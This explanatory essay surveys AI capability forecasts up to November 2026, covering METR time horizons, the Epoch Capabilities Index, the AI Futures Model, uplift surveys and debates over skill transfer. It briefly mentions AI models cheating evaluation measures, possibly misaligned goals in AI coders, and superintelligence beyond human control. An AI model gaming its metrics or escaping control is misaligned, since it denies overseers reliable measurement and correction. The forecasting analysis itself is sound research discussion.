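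*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to think that the requirement could be low. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several workers, because each step depends on the one before. But they can break a month-long project into parts, and they nearly always do so with projects that take years of work. If large projects are collections of smaller tasks, agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could keep far more detailed plans and records than human teams do.

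Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, making the horizon infinite. A curve with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite, so the group prefers a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. METR replies that a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which does reach infinity. Both could be right, since a curve may look exponential for years before its doubling time noticeably shortens. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that replacing his accelerating curve with an exponential one, and changing nothing else, moved his forecast for AC five years later.

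Another explanation for the recent speed-up suggests that growth will slow later. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning (RL), which companies could expand very quickly while it used little of their computing power. Once RL uses a large share, they can expand it only about as fast as their total computing power, so the essay predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo made a similar argument. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.

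### How reliable are the measurements?

Only 19 of METR's software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, according to Cotra, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. The November 2026 update adds much longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates. Timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive, and the cost rises as tasks get longer.

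These problems may affect forecasts less than they seem to. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. If those times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people's speeds, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace in the table. The analysis could not rule out that METR's more skilled participants did the longer tasks, which would be a more serious bias because it could make the doubling time wrong too.

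A constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean constant progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so it is much easier for a model to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to the years when models' horizons were growing through that 2-to-30-minute range could overestimate later growth.

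A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require little knowledge of a particular project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. Based on the ECI scores of the companies' models, Naam estimates 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

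Part of this gap may come from the people chosen for comparison. When METR tested its method on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. A task rated at several hours based on contractors' times may take an experienced employee less than one. Naam also lists three objections he received: ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and some internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks can severely affect an 80% horizon, because even a perfect system would never reach 80% if more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible.

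A constant 33-fold gap would also delay a forecast by only about 20 months, the time five doublings take at the faster pace. Slower growth on real work would delay it much more. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is only four months of data from one company, and it conflicts with earlier evidence. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, though, so they may not have been messy enough to show whether growth is slower on real work.

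### One ability score from many benchmarks

Time horizons come from one organisation's tasks, whereas Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams for people. It estimates how able the test-takers are and how difficult the tests are from the same set of results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the method to a similar index for mathematics, with the formula

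P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is the logistic curve from METR's method. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce the observed results. ECI uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions. This lets Epoch compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

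METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, while the ECI uses item response theory to infer difficulty from how AI models perform. An ECI score therefore has no direct meaning in human terms, and a forecaster who extrapolates it must still work out which score corresponds to a milestone.

The size of a point also depends partly on the formula. On a question with a = 1 and b = 0, a model with ability 0 has a 50% chance of success. An ability of 1 gives 73%, and an ability of 2 gives 88%. The formula treats the two steps as equal, but no independent measurement shows that they are equal amounts of ability. Another reasonable scale could turn a straight line into a curve, which makes it hard to say in absolute terms that progress has become twice as fast. Forecasters can reply that they only need a scale on which past trends predict later results, not a perfect one, and that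 they can test this by leaving out the later results when they fit the trend.

Epoch ran such a test in April 2026 on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each. One was a straight line, which represents steady progress. Another had separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and for earlier models. A third was a line with one bend, placed wherever it best fit the data. The other five were smooth curves that steepened at different rates. From slightest to steepest, they were logarithmic, quadratic, power-law, exponential and hyperbolic, the last of which reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measured its errors over the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated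 this.

Progress had clearly accelerated since 2023 on three of the four measures. Overall, separate trend lines for reasoning models and earlier models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models taking WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

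This exception matters because the other three measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where developers have concentrated their training. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models can't learn the answers, but a company can still train on thousands of similar tasks. If it does, ECI and the time horizon will rise together, but this will be weak evidence of progress in other kinds of work. This is less of a problem for forecasts of AC, since programming is what an AC has to do.

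The test also didn't show which curve forecasters should extend, because several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The forecasts are similar over six months, but over five years the two lines imply steady progress and the hyperbola implies explosive progress.

### The AI Futures Model

Progress in AI depends on researchers and computing power, and AI may increasingly do the researchers' work. All these extrapolations project progress from the passage of time alone, whereas the AI Futures Model simulates its causes. In each simulated period, human and AI labour combine with computing power for experiments to improve an AI company's software. The simulation multiplies this improvement by the computing power available for training to get the effective compute of the next AI models. Higher effective compute makes those models better at coding and research, and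 they then contribute more labour.

The first stage ends with AC. The original version estimated the effective compute needed for AC by extending METR's trend to a required time horizon. It then allowed for slower progress if computing power or staff grew more slowly, and faster progress if AI took over more of the coding. In the second stage, AI improves at research taste until it qualifies as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This stage is short if models already have good taste when coding is automated, and long if the company lacks the computing power for the extra experiments.

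In the third stage, AI does all the research. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but good ideas become harder to find. The group measures the net effect with b, the time each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes six months and b is 0.7, as in the older model behind *AI 2027*, ten doublings take about 19 months. If b is 1.2, the median in the December 2025 version when taste is the only thing improving, they take 13 years. In 38% of that version's simulations, b was below 1. Progress in the full model is faster than this calculation suggests because computing power also grows. In August 2026, the group changed the model so that software improvements take effect only after a new training run, which reduced the chance of a very rapid third stage.

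The group runs the model many times with different input values, which produces a range of dates. Some of those values come from data, but the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The model's structure matters as much as these values. The December 2025 version's forecast for full coding automation is three to five years later than the older model's, more because of corrections to the model than because of new evidence. The older model did not account for software research getting harder as it advances, or for the computing power that experiments need. The forecaster Eli Lifland set his own median for AC about a year and a half later than the model's, partly because the model could still contain unknown errors.

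### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the group had found a measure that it liked better than time horizons. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated coding uplift, the labour uplift of software engineers alone. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift would be 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 would double every five months, and that uplift would be 20 at AC. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Raising the final uplift to 32, the median in the full model, would add only four months. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage, because nobody has to decide whether AC needs a horizon of a month or a century.

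The present uplift is much harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the geometric mean of the estimates was 4. With Kokotajlo's other values unchanged, AC would arrive in May 2029 if the uplift is 1.2 and in September 2027 if it is 4.

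The doubling time comes largely from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's employees reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model in use at the end, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than the trend in Anthropic's models predicted. Employees may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the amount above 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, but the starting value is too high. If that factor has grown, the doubling time is wrong as well.

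Experiments could replace these self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight working hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI. Repeating such tests for each new generation of models could still provide the growth rate that the extrapolation needs.

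AI companies' revenue is easier to observe. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put it at about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The reasoning is that customers pay for useful work, so revenue on that scale would mean AI was doing most of that work. But every earlier fast-growing industry eventually slowed, and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AC or AGI. The group gives revenue extrapolation some weight because AI, unlike earlier products, could in principle do any kind of work.

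By August 2026 the model could use time horizons, uplift or revenue to set the effective compute required for AC. Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three gave similar dates, and called this somewhat encouraging. However, the three results are not independent, because the same people chose the inputs and the same model did the rest of the calculation.

In November, METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic implied, by the group's calculation, that AI had already sped up that progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. Lifland and colleagues then discarded every simulation that did not match the estimate and based their forecast on the rest, which made the dates much earlier. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved somewhat later, because this ruled out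 the simulations in which automation grew fastest.

They also made several simpler extrapolations, including one of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. These mostly put SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Filtering simulations to match a surprising result is sensible if the model is sound and only its input values were wrong. But when a model gave the observed outcome a very low probability, its structure may be wrong, and the simulations that survive filtering share that structure. The group looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion.

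## When do forecasters expect superhuman coders and AI researchers?

The AI Futures Project now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. In December 2025, one of its two main forecasters expected an easier milestone, an Automated Coder (AC), in late 2029, and the other expected it in mid-2032. Many others also moved their forecasts earlier in November 2026, often in response to the same report from METR.

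### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

By the time the scenario *AI 2027* came out, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He still considered 2027 the single most likely year, which can come before the median when a forecaster gives some weight to much later dates. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

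The group has since changed its milestones as well as its dates, so the forecasts in this table are not all for the same event.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | AC |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | AC |
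| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | AC |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | SAR |

The December 2025 forecast gave later dates mainly because the AI Futures Project corrected its model. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The group attributed about two of those five years to assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. Updated inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing needs of experiments added about a year each.

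By April 2026, METR's newer results showed time horizons growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder (AC) would need from three years to one. The AI Futures Project noted that Claude Code's annualized revenue exceeded $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The project's median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) moved about a year and a half earlier.

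The changes in August were smaller. Kokotajlo had already reached similar dates for AC using time horizons, uplift and revenue, and he reached similar dates again by comparing actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Lifland kept a later date, partly because companies might run short of good training data. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, chose January 2029. He thought poor judgement or misaligned goals might limit how useful AI coders become, even if their technical skill keeps growing.

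The uncertainty around these medians is large. Lifland and colleagues also published their 10th and 90th percentile dates. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All three forecasters assumed that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not made this assumption consistently before, so some of the earlier dates may allow for government intervention.

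Other people's forecasts changed in a similar way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how early dates for AGI became popular after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, became less popular during 2025 and regained popularity in early 2026. Over the same period, AI became a little more useful every month.

### The November forecast

On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts, less than three months after their previous ones. All of them expected an SAR in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown, though not very confidently, and they gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Later that month, in the podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027". In August, he had given an SAR a 50% chance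 of arriving before 2029.

An SAR must also qualify as an AC, so the new forecast implies that an AC will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too. That is at least two years earlier than the median Lifland gave in August and more than four years earlier than the one he gave in December 2025.

METR's report on Anthropic prompted the change. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. The 1.7-fold speed-up, which was very unlikely under Lifland and colleagues' model, comes from these two numbers. The group then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive.

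| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
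| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method gives two dates because one version allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The two ECI dates depend on how much AI was helping a year ago. The later date follows if staff reports are accurate, and the earlier one if AI gave no meaningful help then. Davidson's date applies only if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps speeding up AI research without needing more computing power.

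The first three methods ignore how automation could speed up progress further, so their dates could be too late. On the other hand, staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The February date is the boldest because it is less than three months away. Half of the remaining simulations produce an SAR by then, partly because they typically assume that AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research give this assumption some support, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, although only on tasks with checkable results.

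### How much of the change rests on METR's report?

Lifland and colleagues call the report their biggest single source of evidence. The estimate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast assumes that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before overall and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Both numbers are uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the overall figure were only 1.3, which would reduce AI's effect to about 1.24 at the same 80% share. If the overall figure is 1.9 but AI accounts for only half of the increase, its effect is 1.45.

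According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR introduced the 80% figure with the words "We guess". METR also recalculated the acceleration under different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark questions are and got results between 1.1 and 2.9. The public version of the report omits the detailed evidence for one important step, METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute cannot explain the acceleration.

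The forecasters' estimates of how much AI speeds up research have also been unstable. In December 2025 they lowered their estimate of the speedup before AC, which made their dates later. In August 2026 they judged that the speedup was further behind the *AI 2027* scenario than most of the other things they had measured. By November they thought it was five months ahead. AI did become more useful between August and November, but most of the change is probably because they revised their estimate of a speedup that already existed.

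Two methods in the table do not need METR's estimate of the acceleration. Staff reports point to mid-2028 and the task automation data to late 2027, both earlier than Kokotajlo's August median for an SAR. This case for late 2027 or 2028 relies on what Anthropic and its employees say about their own work. METR's estimate matters most for the dates in early and mid-2027.

Some evidence from outside Anthropic also points to earlier dates. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that broke existing trends. He has since found that he was wrong about programming tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check. He had expected AI's time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but Redwood Research now puts it at around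 20 times as long. This was one reason he came to expect faster progress, and it does not depend on METR's report about Anthropic. However, the finding covers only tasks with easily checked results, and a researcher's choice of what to study is often hard to check.

### Other forecasters

Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". He will be surprised but not shocked if nobody slows down and nothing close to an SAR exists at the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had already said enough about their internal progress to justify most of the change in expectations months earlier.

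Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is worried about a more powerful kind of AI. Speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He meant AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. His timeline is far shorter than it was when he made his Olympiad bet in 2022.

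Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted that interview, had argued for more than a year that AI's weakness at learning on the job limits its usefulness. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to equal or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) describes a similar change at the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

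Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind in the other direction. He first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains his later doubts. His main objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research but found nothing about whether an SAR would quickly lead to TED-AI, the step that many people with later dates expect to be difficult. For example, an SAR might still have to collect data from fields outside AI, which could take years.

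He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power for experiments, and that alone could explain much of the faster progress. He finds the very large uplifts that Anthropic's staff report implausible. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because OpenAI's researchers imagined going back to an older model, GPT-5.2, while Tadepalli's calculation is about having no AI help. But the gap is large enough to be a good reason to distrust the highest self-reports.

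In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement), Lambert (2026) argues that competition and anxiety inside the leading companies amplify every concern about AI, and notes that the main dangers people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. This is a good reason not to treat the agreement of many San Francisco researchers on these forecasts as independent evidence. But recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

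That record matters for interpreting surveys, which tend to give the latest dates. The 2023 survey of academics and the combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold predate the evidence that led individual forecasters to change their dates in 2026, and neither is about AC or SAR.

### Disagreements about words and about evidence

People use "superintelligence" for several of these milestones, so it is safer to compare forecasts by what the AI would have to do. Mowshowitz applies the word to both SAR and TED-AI, and Tadepalli treats TED-AI as superintelligence. The AI Futures Project reserves it for much more capable AI, which must be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

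| Event | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | probably in 2027 |
| SAR | Mowshowitz | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Patel | within a couple of years |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | Patel | by 2030 |
| AI more competent than any human expert | Kokotajlo | over 50% before 2029 |
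| AI more competent than any human expert | Ege Erdil | about 20% before 2029 |
| AI much better than humans at almost everything | Christiano | about one in three by November 2027 |

Each of these forecasts either assumes no deliberate slowdown or doesn't mention one. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree about the SAR, but if Kokotajlo's "slightly more likely than not" is typical of the group, the difference is small. Christiano may not disagree with the group at all. His probability is lower than most of the group's range for TED-AI, but it is for more powerful AI by a slightly earlier deadline.

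Kokotajlo and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, make different forecasts for the same event and deadline. Erdil told Patel that they differ mainly over the software-only singularity, in which better AI keeps speeding up research with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. He gives it a 10–20% chance in the next three years because he thinks there is too little evidence that it could happen. Kokotajlo thinks automated research will probably accelerate a great deal and overcome AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do. METR's report cannot settle this because it covers a period when Anthropic's computing power was growing and humans still took part in the research.

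Erdil's median for "full automation" is 2040, 13 years after the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher. Much of that gap exists because the two forecasts are about different events. A company could replace its AI researchers long before machines do all the other work in the economy, so someone could accept both dates.

### Dates for other narrow skills

AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the date of superhuman mathematics now depends mainly on how "superhuman" is defined. AI may already be better than any mathematician who works without it, but mathematicians such as Levent Alpöge were still helping it choose an approach in November 2026.

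Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected such robots years earlier.

Patel uses mathematics to estimate when superhuman AI researchers will arrive. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it learns an unfamiliar game. One critic, Cindy Wu, replies that the hard part is defining a measure that a model cannot improve by cheating. Patel answers that real advances in AI tend to improve results on many different measures at once. This would help a company recognise a good idea after testing it, but the test can take far longer than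 checking a proof.

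## Why might a superhuman skill carry over to other domains, or fail to?

Suppose a model becomes better than any human engineer at writing fast code for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used this example in 2025 to describe two extremes. At one extreme, the skill is attached, as if the model had a separate, weak AI as a tool. The model can use the tool easily, but the tool draws little on the rest of what the model knows. At the other extreme, the skill is integrated. The model writes fast code by combining general reasoning, knowledge of chips and clever strategies learned through practice. After a little more practice, it could reuse all of this in a very different field at least as well as a person who had learned the skill equally well.

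A company with a superhuman AI coder can automate its programming. If the coding skill is integrated, the company has also done much of the work of building a good AI lawyer, but if the skill is attached, it is no closer to building one.

### Could the skill be split off?

Greenblatt's test is whether someone could move the skill into a small model that is otherwise weak. If the skill is attached, this works, and people could use the small model too. They would be slower and clumsier with it than the large model is, mostly for lack of practice. If the skill is integrated, the small model will either be much worse at GPU code or turn out to be generally capable. Chess is clearly a skill that can stand alone, since Stockfish plays far better than any human and does nothing else.

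A developer could try this by training a small model on a large one's answers, which may be the only way to do it. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on an old debate about AI, thinks that language models can learn from each other's outputs but cannot pass on what they have learned more directly. The result of the experiment would be hard to interpret, though. If the small model succeeded, the skill would not need general ability, but the large model might still be using its general ability to do the same job. If the small model failed, it might just have been too small.

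Greenblatt thought the best language models of 2025 were much closer to the attached extreme, particularly in the skills developers had trained most heavily, such as competitive programming. He expected models to move towards integration as they improved, and to be much closer to it by the time they could do virtually all human cognitive work. He thought that even then they would probably integrate their skills less well than people do, and make up for it with speed, wide knowledge and far more practice.

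Several readers doubted the evidence for this shift. Greenblatt had linked to research in which models correctly described behaviour they had learned in training. One reader replied that a model could know it was a specialist in GPU code and still be unable to apply what it had learned to other fields. To do so, it would have to be aware of many of its own rules of thumb, many of those would have to work in other fields, and it would have to be able to apply them there. The research also covered only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, so it couldn't show a trend.

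Greenblatt answered that he relied more on a general impression of how well newer models, such as OpenAI's o3, did at tasks they had not been trained on. But people outside OpenAI don't know which tasks o3 was trained on. The best example anyone offered was GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken. OpenAI could easily have trained o3 on this, since many online photographs carry location data. Older models without o3's reasoning training also did almost as well on a similar test, so the skill may owe little to that training.

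### Reasoning, persistence and fast learning

The simplest argument for transfer is that every field uses reasoning. Barber (2025), in *Will Scaling Reasoning Models Like o3 and R1 Unlock Superhuman Reasoning?*, asked 13 researchers and commentators how far the new reasoning models would generalise. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, thought it wrong to expect minimal transfer, because reasoning is a very general skill that planning, for instance, depends on. Finbarr Timbers, formerly of DeepMind, saw no evidence of general transfer but found it extremely plausible. Many of the others expected some transfer but thought each field would still need extra training. One pointed out that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote better stories than V3, the model it was built from, although DeepSeek had not trained R1 on reasoning alone.

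*AI 2027* gives a more specific argument, based on what it calls long-horizon agency. In his AXRP interview, Eli Lifland describes this as the ability to make steady progress over very many steps. An agent has to notice and correct its mistakes, break a problem into parts, judge whether it is making progress, and change its approach if it isn't. These habits help with many kinds of task, and at many steps within a long one. Lifland therefore thinks that a model may need fewer new skills to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones. Short tasks differ mostly in the knowledge they require, while an agent that can already do 100-year tasks needs only slightly better long-horizon agency to do longer ones.

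Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) applied this idea to other fields in *Takeoff Forecast*. They thought an AI with extremely good research skills could use many of them elsewhere, and they estimated how much it would still have to learn. They measured this against the gap between a typical researcher at a leading AI company and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). By their definitions, an AI already vastly better than the best human researchers would need an improvement of about that size to be as dominant in every other cognitive task. That is a modest distance on their scale, but the figure is a guess.

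They were much less confident about transfer between more similar domains. They gave only a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher or very close to one. This could happen if great engineers and great scientists have the same habits of planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ only in what they know. They gave a 55% chance that the coder's training would have left out skills that a researcher needs, and a 30% chance that a harder scientific problem would prevent the transfer. So although both forecasters believe in transfer, they did not expect it to be enough by itself to turn an AI programmer into an AI researcher.

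In a comment on software entrepreneur Steve Newman's essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one reader complained that the step from AI research to all other domains was under-argued for something so important. Lifland conceded that he and Kokotajlo hadn't got around to justifying it thoroughly. Besides agency, he cited data efficiency, arguing that once AI systems can learn from fewer examples than people need, they can quickly pick up whatever a new field requires.

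This second argument doesn't assume that anything about programming is useful in law. A fast learner could start law knowing nothing about it and still be ahead of everyone within weeks. But current systems lack the ability to learn that efficiently. Ruthenis writes in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that deep learning still needs much more data than people do to develop a given ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves considered it possible that research requires efficient learning and engineering doesn't, in which case a superhuman coder could arrive without that ability. Even a fast learner would also need something to learn from, which in many fields means data from the real world.

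The agency argument implies that superhuman programming skill would transfer strongly to other domains but arrive late, an awkward consequence that Newman drew out in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. Lifland had told him that a programming project lasting months is often vague and its intermediate results are hard to check, much like other kinds of work. Lifland therefore expected AI to automate programming not long before it mastered fuzzier skills. Newman replied that a superhuman coder would then have to be close to a general intelligence, and that people would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help.

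Later evidence counts somewhat against Lifland's premise. Redwood Research found that AI agents can manage much longer programming jobs when the results are easy to check, so they evidently learned to persist at such work well before they could do vaguer work of the same length. If persistence transferred freely, the gap between the two kinds of work should be smaller. Persistence may still transfer in part, because a persistent agent could fail at vague tasks through poor judgement.

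### A programmer that writes its own tools

A superhuman programmer could also become superhuman at other things by writing programs that do them. Someone replying to Greenblatt suggested this after noticing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often answered questions by writing code instead of working out the answer itself. For example, a model that is bad at chess can write a chess engine, and one that is bad at making timetables can write a program that searches through millions of them.

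This works even if the programming skill is attached in Greenblatt's sense. The finished program performs the task, so the model doesn't have to reuse the strategies that made it a good programmer in the other domain. The program can also be arbitrarily narrow.

Someone still has to know what the program should do, which is easy for chess but not for a diplomatic letter. A programmer could train another model to write the letter, but would then need a way to grade letters. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who also answered Barber, thought the important question was whether expert coding and mathematics models can easily set up a grader for each new field. If they can, developers can repeat the training that worked for mathematics wherever they want. The gain in each field then comes from new training, as it would if human engineers had built the grader.

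A model must also think of writing the tool, but the coding agent that failed at chess endgames did not. A model with good agency skills would be more likely to think of it, so the tool-writing argument partly depends on the agency argument.

### Does intelligence have a common core?

All these arguments reflect a much older disagreement about whether intelligence is mostly one thing or many separate abilities. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in a series of blog posts, now a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and each invention makes others possible. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI might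 pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours.

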